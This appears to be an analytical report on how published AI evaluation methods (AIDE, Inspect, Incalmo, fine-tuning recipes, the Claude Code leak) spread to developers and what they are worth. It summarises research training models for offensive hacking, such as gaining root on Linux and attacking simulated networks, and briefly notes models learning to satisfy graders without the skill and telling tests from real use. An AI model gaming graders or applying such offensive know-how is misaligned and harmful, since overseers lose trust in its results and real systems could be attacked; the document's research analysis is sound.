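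Normann and colleagues at TU Wien used demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3 4B, a very small open-weight model, to gain full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary user's account. They trained it on generated practice machines that shared no passwords, file paths or similar details with the final test. The model's success rate rose from 40.8% to 79.2% after the demonstrations and to 93.3% after reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time, but the small model did better when both were limited to five turns.

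The small model solved every test that resembled a kind of weakness it had met in training, but succeeded in only two of ten runs on the one kind that the researchers had kept out. Gemma 4 31B, a larger open-weight model with no such training, succeeded in all ten runs on that kind. When the researchers added a bonus for finishing in fewer turns, the small model learned to try familiar tricks before looking for evidence that they would work. Its success rate on new practice machines peaked at 90% and later fell to 75%, while it kept succeeding on the machines it trained on.

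Fine-tuning is still uncommon in published work on security agents. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) cites a survey by Shahriar and colleagues in which only eight of more than 160 papers used reinforcement learning or a related method. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) lists two other examples from 2025, Pentest-R1 and CyberRL, which also trained open-weight models on capture-the-flag puzzles.

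The table compares what each team published. The scores come from different tests, so they don't show which recipe is best.

| Study | Model | Reported result on security tasks | What the team published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | No clear gain on the hardest puzzles | High-level account, without the fine-tuned weights |
| Zhuo and colleagues, Cyber-Zero, 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 22.0% to 33.4% | Code repository |
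| Zhuo and colleagues, CTF-Dojo, 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 22.0% to 31.9% | Commitment to release the code and data-processing software |
| Muzsai and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | 35% to 88%, best of eight attempts | Puzzles and training code |
| Normann and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3 4B | 40.8% to 93.3% | Code, settings, training data, trained models and records of test runs |

Normann and colleagues, who released the most, acknowledge that attackers could misuse their work. They argue that they used only weaknesses that were already public, and that the release lets others check the results and study defences. In the CTF-Dojo paper, Zhuo and colleagues admit that their approach makes powerful security agents easier to train, but believe that open research with safeguards will strengthen defence. Although *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for simulated attacks, tested models without training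 any, it describes a more cautious plan to remove sensitive details from its materials and records of runs before releasing them.

### Who can use a recipe

A frontier laboratory could use any of these recipes but probably has the least to gain from them. It already has its own training software and teacher models, and it has trained its models extensively as agents. OpenAI's poor results in security suggest that a little more training on puzzles adds hardly anything to such a model. New tasks with reliable graders might be more useful to a laboratory than another developer's training procedure, because it can add the tasks to its existing training.

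Smaller developers can gain more, because they often start from an open-weight model that has had less training of this kind. The computing can be cheap. Normann and colleagues estimate that training their final model cost about $121, and the reinforcement learning took less than half a day on four data-centre GPUs. That estimate excludes the other versions they trained for comparison, the researchers' time and the work of building the practice machines. A team that wants the same skill can avoid much of this expense by reusing the published code and settings. For a new skill, it would have to build new tasks and a new grader.

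People who use open-weight models without training them can download the TU Wien model and run it on a single consumer graphics card. Users with some technical skill can improve a model themselves on a small budget. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that modest amounts of computing, used for methods that included training a model on its own attempts, considerably improved its performance on capture-the-flag puzzles. People who can reach a model only through its developer's service can't apply a fine-tuning recipe unless the service offers fine-tuning, and even then the developer can refuse training data that looks dangerous.

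## How developers take up a published method

Developers can use a published method in three ways. They can copy the scaffold or prompt into a product, train a model on successful runs from the scaffold, or train a model on the evaluation's own tasks without the scaffold. These approaches have different requirements and tend to fail in different ways.

### Copying the scaffold or prompt

To copy a method, a developer needs its description or code, a model to run it with, and some of the developer's own tasks to check that it helps. The running cost can matter more than the work of copying, because the developer pays for the scaffold's extra steps every time a customer uses the product. For example, if a company's coding agent costs $1 per task in a plain loop and $3 when a second copy of the model reviews every step, adding the reviewer costs an extra $2,000 a day at 1,000 tasks a day.

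A copied method may fail because it doesn't suit the developer's model, or because its designers built it for a narrower job. *ML-Dev-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of everyday machine-learning work, includes a test of AIDE, an agent built for data-science competitions. AIDE outputs a program and its score, and treats every other file as an intermediate step. Some of the benchmark's tasks don't call for a score, so the testers had to retrieve AIDE's results from its working folder. This is a minor inconvenience in a test, but a company would have to fix it before selling the agent.

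### Training on the scaffold's successful runs

A company can also use a scaffold temporarily, then train its model to work without it. It runs the scaffold on many tasks and keeps the successful runs as training demonstrations. In the library example, the reviewer might advise the agent to change the due date once instead of rewriting eleven fine calculations. The company would rewrite that advice as the model's own reasoning before training on it. If the training works, the model will use such shortcuts in the plain loop, at the old price of $1 per task.

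Training a model on successful runs requires a working scaffold, many tasks, a reliable way to check the results, computing power and a model whose weights the company can change. If the scaffold succeeds on 40% of tasks, collecting 2,000 successful runs takes 5,000 attempts, which cost $15,000 at $3 each. If training costs another $5,000, the company recovers the $20,000 in ten days by no longer paying for the reviewer. A team that handles only ten customer tasks a day would need almost three years.

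The demonstrations cover only problems the scaffold solved, so they contain too many easy ones. This may have happened with CTF-Dojo, where much of the gain came from high-school puzzles. Some of a scaffold's benefits also can't be trained into a model. A model can learn to plan or to set time limits on its commands, but it still can't read a file without a tool that can open it.

Failed runs can also be useful as training data. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the AIDE scaffold with five models on 17 machine-learning competitions and recorded what each program printed, including error messages. They used 497,056 of these programs to train a small model that predicts a program's output without running it. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models prompted to do the same. Consulting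 the small model before choosing which programs to run improved the agent's average result by up to 22.1%. The new programs came from the same 17 competitions, so the small model might do much worse on unfamiliar ones. The method also improves AIDE rather than replacing it, so the agent still needs the scaffold.

### Training on the released tasks

A developer who trains on an evaluation's tasks needs the tasks, the grader and a good deal of computing power, but not the evaluator's scaffold. The tasks in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), for example, are 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning models. An agent has up to 24 hours for each competition, so ten attempts at every competition could take 18,000 hours of machine time. Reinforcement learning usually needs far more than ten attempts.

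Other researchers have since built on MLE-bench. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes how two later projects, MLE-Dojo and MLE-Smith, added more, and more varied, tasks. It also presents a system for training machine learning engineering agents by reinforcement learning. It argues that the gains from a scaffold are specific to that scaffold, and that training should give the model skills it can use in any scaffold. MLE-bench thus led to a training environment within about eighteen months, although the later teams had to build many more tasks.

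The main risk is that the model learns to satisfy the grader without learning the skill. In MLE-bench, an agent must train a model to make its predictions and may not write the answers in by hand. Chan and colleagues used a language model to check for handwritten answers, and it flagged 14.1% of the medal-winning runs by o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Human reviewers found that every flag was a false alarm. People can review a few dozen flags in a test, but nobody reads most of the runs in training. A developer who withheld the reward from every flagged run would wrongly penalize about one in seven of o1-preview's medal-winning runs.

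A developer can also improve its scores on the released tasks without improving the model much at anything else. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) gives this as a reason for using external evaluations, which help the company check that it isn't just teaching Claude to pass in-house tests.

### AIDE

The best evidence that a developer took up a method is the developer's own statement. Auto-GPT's creator, for example, said that a description of ARC Evals' tests had inspired him. Reused code also proves that somebody copied a method, but not that copying it improved anything. Timing is the weakest evidence, because a model that improves at a task soon after a method for it appears might have improved anyway.

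AIDE is the clearest case of reused code. The start-up Weco AI released the agent as open-source software in April 2024 (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025, *AIDE*). OpenAI tested it in MLE-bench that October, and METR used it in RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks, in November.

AIDE treats a machine-learning problem as a search for the best program,

*s*\* = arg max *h*(*s*),

where *s* is a program and *h*(*s*) is its score, such as its accuracy on data held back from training. The model writes several first drafts, and AIDE runs them and records their scores. After that, the model either repairs a draft that crashed or makes one change to the best working program. AIDE stores each new program in a tree, attached to the one it came from, so a bad change costs only one step. It shows the model a short summary of past attempts instead of the whole record. A fixed rule decides which program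 to work on next, so the model can't abandon the search.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o with AIDE and two other open-source scaffolds. The model earned a medal in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with ResearchAgent, a scaffold from an academic benchmark. With AIDE, o1-preview earned a medal in 16.9% of attempts. Chan and colleagues noticed that the other two scaffolds often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until time ran out or it had produced 500 programs. Developers can use this observation without adopting AIDE, because almost any scaffold can be made to keep an agent working.

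OpenAI also changed AIDE, and these changes are the only part of the scaffold that came from the evaluation. For example, it shortened overlong previews of the data and made AIDE treat a program as faulty if it produced no file to submit. Most good engineers would probably have made similar repairs after watching a few runs fail. *TimeSeriesGym* (2025), a later benchmark, reused the latest version of AIDE and made its own repairs. It did not directly adopt OpenAI's changes because AIDE had been updated since then and some of the changes didn't fit the new tasks.

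Ko and colleagues say that most later agents for machine-learning engineering build on AIDE. *MLE-Dojo* (2025), one of the projects that extended MLE-bench, connects AIDE to its own tasks without changing AIDE's core logic. These are research projects, and none is evidence that a large AI company built AIDE into a product or trained a model on its runs.

OpenAI's evaluation, MLE-bench, probably helped AIDE spread by showing how well it worked. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), which uses AIDE on a spaceflight problem, introduces the agent by citing its MLE-bench results. Weco, the start-up that developed AIDE, had already reported that it beat about half of the human competitors, on average, in 16 fairly simple Kaggle competitions. But OpenAI's comparison was more persuasive because it was independent, and it found that the same model did about twice as well with AIDE as with the next-best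 agent.

In METR's test, according to Jiang and colleagues, AIDE with o1-preview outscored human experts on average within the first six hours, but the experts later caught up. AIDE did best at speeding up a small piece of GPU code, where it beat all nine human experts. It did worse on tasks with large amounts of existing code, or where one improvement took several steps. A developer could conclude from these results that AIDE suits problems with a quick, reliable score, and avoid spending time trying it on others.

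### Inspect

UK AISI built Inspect and released it in May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* lists AI developers among the intended users, along with start-ups, academics and other governments. The software handles prompts, tool use, conversations and grading, and other people can add new elicitation techniques, according to its documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. A developer could use these parts to build an agent, or as tasks and graders for training.

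Most of the Inspect users that UK AISI names are evaluators. Its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. Apollo said Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". METR built its cloud evaluation platform on Inspect, and other governments have also adopted Inspect.

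These organisations' own statements are strong evidence that they use Inspect, but not that it has made any model more capable. UK AISI names no developer that trained a better model or built a better product with it. A large company already has software for running thousands of tests, so it may have little reason to switch. Inspect could be more useful to a small company that wants to start reinforcement learning, because the company would otherwise have to build sandboxes for running an agent's code and a way to record the results.

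### Incalmo

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic created Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's general plan for attacking a network into computer commands. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Cyber Toolkits* reported a test of six models on ten simulated networks, most with 25 to 50 computers. No model completed an attack without Incalmo, but with it, models fully succeeded on five networks and partly succeeded on four more.

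The researchers built some of the tools for these particular networks, which nobody was defending. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers would need new tools to threaten real networks. A developer who copied Incalmo might therefore gain much less than the results suggest.

Later Claude models needed the Incalmo toolkit less. In a January 2026 post quoted by the website RedGem, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on "a minority of the networks" with only standard open-source tools. On one network, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without Incalmo in two of five trials, where the older Sonnet 3.5 had misjudged the situation and stopped. But on five of nine networks, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress without the toolkit.

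This is what we would expect to see if Anthropic had trained Claude on successful Incalmo runs, but the timing is the only public evidence that it did. Anthropic had the toolkit, the networks and the ability to train the model, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on the Incalmo networks, so it tested the model on them before release. Other work could also explain the result. Anthropic says that it worked on making Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and repairing software flaws for defenders, and general improvements in coding and planning would help as well.

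The result also suggests that a published toolkit can lose value quickly. A developer who spent months adapting Incalmo for a 2025 model might find that the next model could do part of the job with ordinary tools.

### Searching for flaws with Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic described how it set Claude Mythos Preview to search for software flaws. Anthropic designed the approach itself, so other developers could have learned something new from the description. To test whether the description helped them, someone would have to run another model with both Anthropic's approach and an ordinary one, on the same software and with the same budget. No such comparison seems to be public.

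The outside evidence mostly concerns the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as Mythos's discoveries. If AISLE is right, a developer may not need a model like Mythos to find some of these flaws, though recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large program without knowing where to look. The claim also doesn't show whether Anthropic's approach works better than the methods security companies already use.

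Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. The program's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the set-up worked better than earlier tools. But those tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so there may have been few flaws left to find.

Epoch AI found that new reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had meanwhile offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to use the model. These counts therefore also can't show whether the increase came from a better model, a better way of using it, or much more money spent on searching.

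### The Claude Code leak

An accidental leak gave developers far more detail than any evaluation has published. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic leaked the source code of Claude Code, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026). According to VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked*, developers copied the roughly 512,000 lines across GitHub within hours, and thousands of them studied the code. The weights of Anthropic's models did not leak, so a rival could run Claude Code only with its own model or through Anthropic's paid service.

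People reused the code. By the next day, Anthropic had got GitHub to remove more than 8,000 copies and adaptations, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Newser's *Anthropic Accidently Leaks Code Behind Its Hit Tool*. Somebody also rewrote the scaffold in another programming language. IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* quotes Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, as saying that this version didn't infringe copyright and couldn't be taken down.

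No published measurement seems to show that a rival's product improved because of the leak. VentureBeat called the code a "literal blueprint" for competitors when the news broke, but that was a prediction. A convincing test would compare a rival's agent from before the leak with one from after it, using the same model and tasks that neither agent had seen. Even then, the rival would probably have made many other changes between the two versions. Engineers can also borrow an idea from leaked code without copying a line, and their company would have good legal reasons not to disclose it.

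Competitors may have gained only modestly from the Claude Code leak. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* points out that OpenAI was already deliberately publishing parts of its own harness, so competitors could study a similar product legally. METR had also found no advantage for Claude Code on tasks that ran unattended, although competitors may have learned more about how to make an agent pleasant to work with. Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year, which gave them a strong reason to study it.

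Gundlach and colleagues point out that a leaked scaffold that works with any model could improve many models at once, with little adaptation. A company can reduce this risk by making its scaffold rely on outside services that only legitimate users can reach.

### Who borrowed from whom

An evaluation can leak a method only if the evaluators invented it. The table shows where each method came from and the best available evidence that others used it.

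| Method | Inventor | Evidence of uptake | Evidence that it improved another developer's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in ARC Evals' tests | ARC Evals, an evaluator | Statement by Auto-GPT's creator | None |
| AIDE | Weco AI, a start-up | Reused code | Better results in research agents |
| OpenAI's repairs to AIDE | OpenAI, as evaluator | None found | None |
| Inspect | AISI, an evaluator | Statements by other evaluators | None |
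| Incalmo | Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic | Anthropic's reuse of the test networks, and timing | None |
| Approach to searching for flaws with Mythos | Anthropic | None found | None |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Reused code, after an accidental leak | None |

Auto-GPT is the only case in the table where the maker of a new agent credits an evaluator's work. The agent METR tested performed poorly, so the description of it seems to have given Auto-GPT's creator the idea of building an autonomous agent, but not a way to make one work well.

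Evaluators often borrow scaffolds because it saves time and lets them test methods that people already use. OpenAI took AIDE, OpenHands and ResearchAgent from public projects for MLE-bench, and METR uses ReAct, which came from academic research. Developers could already download these scaffolds, but a report can still show them which of three public scaffolds works best and why the other two fail, and they may find that more useful than the code.

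Developers also share methods privately with evaluators, as OpenAI did with its Codex guide. If METR had published the guide with its evaluation, it would have leaked OpenAI's method.

Evaluators and developers are harder to separate when a company tests its own models. Anthropic helped make Incalmo and designed the approach to searching for flaws with Mythos, and it also sells the models it tested with them. A rival that copies either method is learning from Anthropic's research team, which can use the same method in Anthropic's own products long before publishing it.

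## How much developers would have found anyway

A rival that copies Anthropic's approach to finding software flaws might have thought of something similar a month later. In that case, the publication gave it only a month's head start. The counterfactual gain is the improvement a developer owes to a publication, beyond what it would have had without it. It depends on time as well as size:

*G* = Δ × *T*

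Δ is how much the method improves the developer's own system. This can differ from the improvement in the report because the developer starts with a different model and scaffold. *T* is how long the developer would have taken to invent the method or learn of it from somebody else if nobody had published the report.

Two cases with invented numbers illustrate the formula. A leading laboratory reads about a scaffold that raises its agent's score by 8 points, which its own engineers would have built two months later. Its gain is 8 × 2, or 16 point-months. A weaker developer reads the same report, and the scaffold raises its agent's score by 30 points. It would have needed six months to find the method itself, so its gain is 30 × 6, or 180 point-months, about eleven times as much.

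The formula weights every point equally, which can mislead. The laboratory's 8 points may let an AI system do something no system could do before, while the weaker developer's 30 points may only let it match products anyone can buy. If the laboratory already uses the scaffold privately, it gains nothing from the report.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Points on different tests aren't comparable, so it is hard to say which of two methods helps more. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a method raises the test score of a model trained with computation *C*. Researchers estimate *C*′, the computation needed to train a model that reaches the higher score without the method. The compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*, so a gain of 5 means the method helps as much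 as using five times the training computation would.

Davidson and colleagues sorted methods into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and better fine-tuning data. They took their numbers from other researchers' papers. Matching the improvement from most methods would take more than 5 times the training compute, and for some more than 20 times, about the same range that AISI cites. When a method required fine-tuning, it typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

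Google trained several sizes of its PaLM model on the same amount of text, so training computation was proportional to the number of weights. On school mathematics problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-weight version more than moving up to 540 billion weights did. The prompting was therefore equivalent to multiplying training computation by about 540/62, or roughly 9.

When no such pair of models was available, Davidson and colleagues sometimes assumed that each doubling of training computation adds the same number of points to a test score. On one mathematics test, 200 times more training computation added about 20 points. A better way of training a verifier added 8 points, so under this assumption it was equivalent to about 8 times more training computation (200 to the power of 8/20). By the same method, fine-tuning combined with majority voting was equivalent to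 1.2 million times more training computation on that test. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some of these estimates seem implausibly high.

The numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Google hadn't trained its largest PaLM model on enough text for its size, which exaggerates the gain from the prompt. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains on newer models. Researchers may also prefer to publish the tests on which their methods do best. For many scaffolds, the gain is undefined, because no amount of training computation would let a model do the task without the scaffold.

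A gain measured on a small model may not hold for a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studies pretraining methods, therefore treats the gain as a function *f*(*C*) of the amount of computation *C*. If the old method uses *C*, the new method matches its result with *C*/*f*(*C*).

Newer estimates for elicitation are scarce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after the first training run triple efficiency each year. At that rate, receiving all of these improvements two months early would make a developer about 1.2 times as efficient as it otherwise would be, and receiving them six months early would make it about 1.7 times as efficient. A single published method would usually contribute only a small part of that gain.

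*TasteVal* (2026) measures how efficiently AI systems use computation for research experiments, rather than how much training a method replaces. With a special scaffold, Claude Opus 5 was 1.38 times as efficient as the same model at its highest reasoning setting. That gain equals about 1.4 months of progress, but total costs rose by 53%. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the scaffold may not have helped. By comparison, Gundlach and colleagues' most extreme scaffold changes were worth roughly two years of falling prices.

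These figures all estimate the size of an improvement, not how long a developer would take to find it. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computation used to train notable frontier models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, so a compute-equivalent gain of 9 equals about a year and a half of growth. But a developer who hadn't read the chain-of-thought paper might not have needed that long to try asking a model to show its working.

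### Methods found more than once

Several groups developed step-by-step prompting around the same time. Davidson and colleagues report that in 2021, Nye and colleagues improved a model's arithmetic by having it write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. The chain-of-thought paper came out in 2022, and by 2023 three other groups had published improvements on it. The later groups could read the earlier papers, so they may not have found the idea independently. Still, if any one of these papers hadn't appeared, most developers would probably soon have learned the idea from the others.

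Auto-GPT was the most popular new project on GitHub in April 2023, and programmers soon built many similar agents. Researchers published Reflexion and Voyager that same year, as well as LATS, which combined several earlier agent designs and outperformed them. Because so many people were working on the same problem, the description that inspired Auto-GPT probably advanced the field by only weeks or months.

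Simple repairs can take little time to find. METR substantially improved o1-preview's performance as an agent with a few days of work. One of its researchers estimated that, for earlier models, a small amount of effort could fix about half of the failures METR classed as spurious. METR didn't build these models, so a competent developer watching its own agent fail would probably find many of the same repairs.

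*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a study led by Princeton researchers, tested how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with a small computing budget and no outside help. The researchers used a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model and allowed eight GPU-hours, which cost less than $36. The original agent solved 58% of a set of high-school security puzzles on a single attempt, and the researchers raised this to above 81%.

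Part of that improvement came from comparing one attempt with several, since the gains were largest where the agent could start again. The agent had no outside help, but the researchers drew on published work when choosing methods to test. The study therefore shows how few resources a small team needs to apply known ideas, but not how long the team would have taken to invent them.

### Programs that search for scaffolds

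Software can now do part of the search for a better scaffold. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe a program that keeps the model fixed and looks for

*H*\* = arg max 𝔼[*r*(τ, *x*)],

the scaffold *H* that earns the highest average reward *r* over tasks *x* and the runs τ that it produces. A coding agent reads the code of the scaffolds tried so far, their scores, and full records of their runs. It works out why some of them failed and writes new versions. The program then tests these and saves the results for the next round. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. Lee and colleagues think this became practical only in early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough.

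On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 76.4% with a scaffold the program found, compared with 74.7% with Terminus-KIRA, a strong scaffold built by hand. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 37.6% with a scaffold from the search, compared with 35.5% with the best earlier scaffold. Each lead amounts to fewer than two tasks, and Lee and colleagues ran the search on the same tasks they used for the final scores, so chance or overfitting could explain the differences.

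The mathematics experiment is better evidence that the results can transfer. Using one small open-weight model, the program found a method for looking up similar solved problems, and this method also helped four other models. Across all five models, accuracy on 200 new problems rose by an average of 4.7 points, but a standard lookup method already provided 3.4 of those points.

Lee and colleagues also tested what information the search needs. In a text-classification experiment, the median scaffold reached 34.6% accuracy when the coding agent saw only code and scores. Adding written summaries raised this to 34.9%, and adding full records of the runs instead of summaries raised it to 50.0%. Developers can record their own agents, so they don't need an evaluator's transcripts to begin a search. But the result suggests that full transcripts give developers far more useful information than scores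 with a summary of what went wrong.

However, searching for scaffolds may not be the best use of a budget. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* compared a different search program with making five attempts and letting the model choose the best. On an updated version of the same 89 tasks, with no tests to show whether an attempt had succeeded, repeated attempts raised the average score of three models from 68.2% to 72.3%. The scaffold search scored 67.4% with a similar budget, and it gave no improvement on tasks kept out of the search. It did much better on ARC-AGI-3, where adapting the scaffold to each game beat repeated refinement with a fixed scaffold by 80%. The search ran for only five rounds, so a longer one might have done better on the command-line tasks.

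Newer programs may have overcome some of these problems. *HarnessFlow* (2026) reports average test scores 10.89 points above a plain scaffold and 3.95 points above Meta-Harness across six benchmarks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a search that uses five benchmarks at once, because earlier studies found that gains often shrank or disappeared on new tasks.

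If these programs become reliable, a developer could find many scaffold improvements in hours, and *T* would be very short. Most of the programs currently need tasks that a computer can grade. They also benefit from publications, since Lee and colleagues began their TerminalBench-2 search with two publicly available scaffolds. A description of a good scaffold can therefore save a developer time even if a program does the rest of the work.

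### Improvements that took longer

OpenAI took one to two years to find some of the most valuable improvements to GPT-3. It described the model in 2020, trained a version to browse the web in 2021, and published InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, in 2022. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 to browse improved its answers to long questions as much as 13 times more training computation would. For InstructGPT, they estimate the equivalent of more than 3,900 times more computation, measured by how often people preferred its answers, but they call this figure too optimistic because OpenAI had trained the model to win such comparisons. A weaker developer could have needed longer than OpenAI to find these improvements without the publications.

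A method can also exist for months before anybody tries it on the right model. After OpenAI released o1-preview, people substantially improved its coding by running it in scaffolds such as AIDE, which was already available when the model came out. In a case like this, a report that only tests an existing scaffold with a new model could save other developers some time.

Expensive methods may take longer to spread because developers hesitate to pay for them. The improved verifier described above required 800,000 human judgements about individual steps of mathematical solutions, which is more than 1,100 hours of work at five seconds each. A developer could think of this method quickly but put off trying it until somebody else showed that it worked.

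Some companies also have knowledge that outsiders can't easily reproduce. Opus 4.6 got its highest score on TerminalBench-2, 81.8%, with a scaffold called ForgeCode. Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce that score from the public code and suspect that it relied on unpublished components. Leading companies can also train their own models and read reasoning that they hide from customers. A report that revealed this kind of knowledge, such as OpenAI's private Codex guide, could save outsiders much more time than a description of an ordinary scaffold.

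The available evidence probably makes rediscovery look faster than it is. When two groups publish the same idea, anyone can see the rediscovery, but if a company keeps a method secret and nobody else finds it for two years, the public may never learn about the delay. Davidson and colleagues leave open who found past improvements and what resources they needed.

### When newer models no longer need a method

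A published method can lose its value before the developer would have found it. If the developer needs time *A* to build it, and a newer model makes it unnecessary after time *L*, the counterfactual gain becomes

*G* = Δ × (min(*T*, *L*) − *A*),

or zero if the developer can't finish it in time. Suppose the weaker developer in the earlier example takes one month to build the scaffold and moves after four months to a model that doesn't need it. Its gain falls from 180 point-months to 30 × 3, or 90.

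Step-by-step prompting has already lost most of its value for models trained to reason before they answer. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) says harnesses are built on assumptions about what Claude can't do by itself, which "grow stale" as Claude improves. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly predicts that detailed instructions and tricks for looking up information will become unnecessary as models improve. But a model will still need a harness for any task too long for its context window.

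Developers can also try to train a scaffold's benefits into a model. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested when this works by training student models on records of a scaffolded model's runs. On competition mathematics, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 43.6% in a scaffold that called it 85 times and combined its solutions. A student of the same size, answering in a single call, levelled off at about 36%, but a student with 4 billion parameters closed the gap.

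Gai and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a model can answer only whether a road leads directly from one town to another. A scaffold can use those answers to find out whether any route connects two distant towns, by keeping a list of the towns reached so far and asking about the roads out of each. The student must determine this in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Gai and colleagues prove that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no such student can answer correctly for every map, even with brief written reasoning.

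Longer reasoning can overcome this limit. In a test on arithmetic, a model trained to write out more steps eventually beat a scaffolded model that wrote fewer. Simpler scaffolds were also easier for student models of the same size to learn. A complicated scaffold may therefore keep some of its value until the developer moves to a larger model or one that reasons for longer. The experiments used small models, so they don't show how soon a leading model will do as well without a particular scaffold.

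*DarwinX* (2026) describes taking a scaffold selected with a GPT model and running it unchanged on a Claude model. Its developers haven't measured how much of a scaffold's benefit remains when a company replaces the model, though they say the experiment would be cheap. The result would help a company estimate *L* much better.

The formula also leaves out the benefit of training a model on the scaffold's successful runs. The model keeps what it learned after the developer stops using the scaffold.

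### Who gains most, and when

Small teams that rent a leading model probably gain the most from a method when it is new. Their model is capable enough to use it, and unlike leading laboratories, they are unlikely to have built an equivalent.

Weaker models don't always gain more from elicitation methods. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefited more from these methods, and that small versions of Toolformer, a model trained to use tools, struggled to learn to use them. In the TerminalBench-2 results that Lee and colleagues list, the best and worst scaffolds differ by about 24 points for both Opus 4.6 and the much weaker Haiku 4.5, although that difference nearly triples Haiku's score.

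After a few months, free scaffolds may include the method, and the original report then mainly helps newcomers who don't know which one to choose. Once leading models no longer need the method, it mostly benefits people using older or cheaper models. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) describes software intended to make agents 90% cheaper by adapting scaffolds to smaller models. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) studies strong models that build scaffolds for weaker ones. So a technique that a leading company has removed from its products could still help someone running an open-weight model at home.

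### The world without the report

Nobody can observe what would have happened if an evaluator hadn't published a method. A developer's engineers might believe they would have found it within a month, but it is easy to think an idea was obvious after reading it. Dated internal plans would be better evidence, since they could show that the company was already working on it, but companies have little reason to share such plans with outsiders.

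The answer also depends on how many publications we assume had never appeared. If one paper on step-by-step prompting were missing, developers could have learned the idea from another, but without any of these papers, each developer would have had to find it alone. Each paper could therefore have made little difference on its own, even if together they saved developers a great deal of time. An estimate for one evaluator's report would understate what would change if every evaluator stopped publishing methods.

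An experiment could measure part of the effect of publishing a scaffold. Researchers could give one group of teams a description of the scaffold and another group only its score, with the same model and budget, then record how long the second group took to match that score. Automated search would make this cheaper, because researchers could run the same search program with and without the published scaffold as a starting point. But the coding model doing the search would probably have trained on years of published work about scaffolds, so even the runs without the scaffold would benefit from earlier publications.

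## Arguments for and against publishing the methods

To decide whether to publish, evaluators would need to know how much harm faster progress does and how much everybody else gains from the information, as well as having a good estimate of the counterfactual gain. Paul Christiano, who in 2023 ran the Alignment Research Center, ARC Evals' parent organisation, makes the fullest case for publishing. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argues that telling people what AI systems can and can't do reduces the risk from powerful AI, even if it also brings more money into the field and speeds it up.

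Christiano's argument covers publishing test tasks, results, and accounts of what agents do well and badly, but it covers agent designs only if they are small improvements and hard to separate from the results. In the earlier example of the simulated break-in, readers can't understand the jump from 10 exercises to 20 without knowing that the evaluators added a plan and a reviewer, so his argument would cover disclosing those additions, though not obviously releasing the code. He was also hesitant about speeding up agent development on purpose, and strongly discouraged anyone from doing it as a way to make AI safer.

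### Why better information might lower risk

Companies base a model's security on what a thief could do with it, so a company that underestimates its model will spend too little on security. Governments respond only to dangerous capabilities they have heard of. Even a cautious developer can make mistakes if it wrongly believes its model can't tell a test from real use. For reasons like these, Christiano thinks realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, though he says the effect is hard to quantify.

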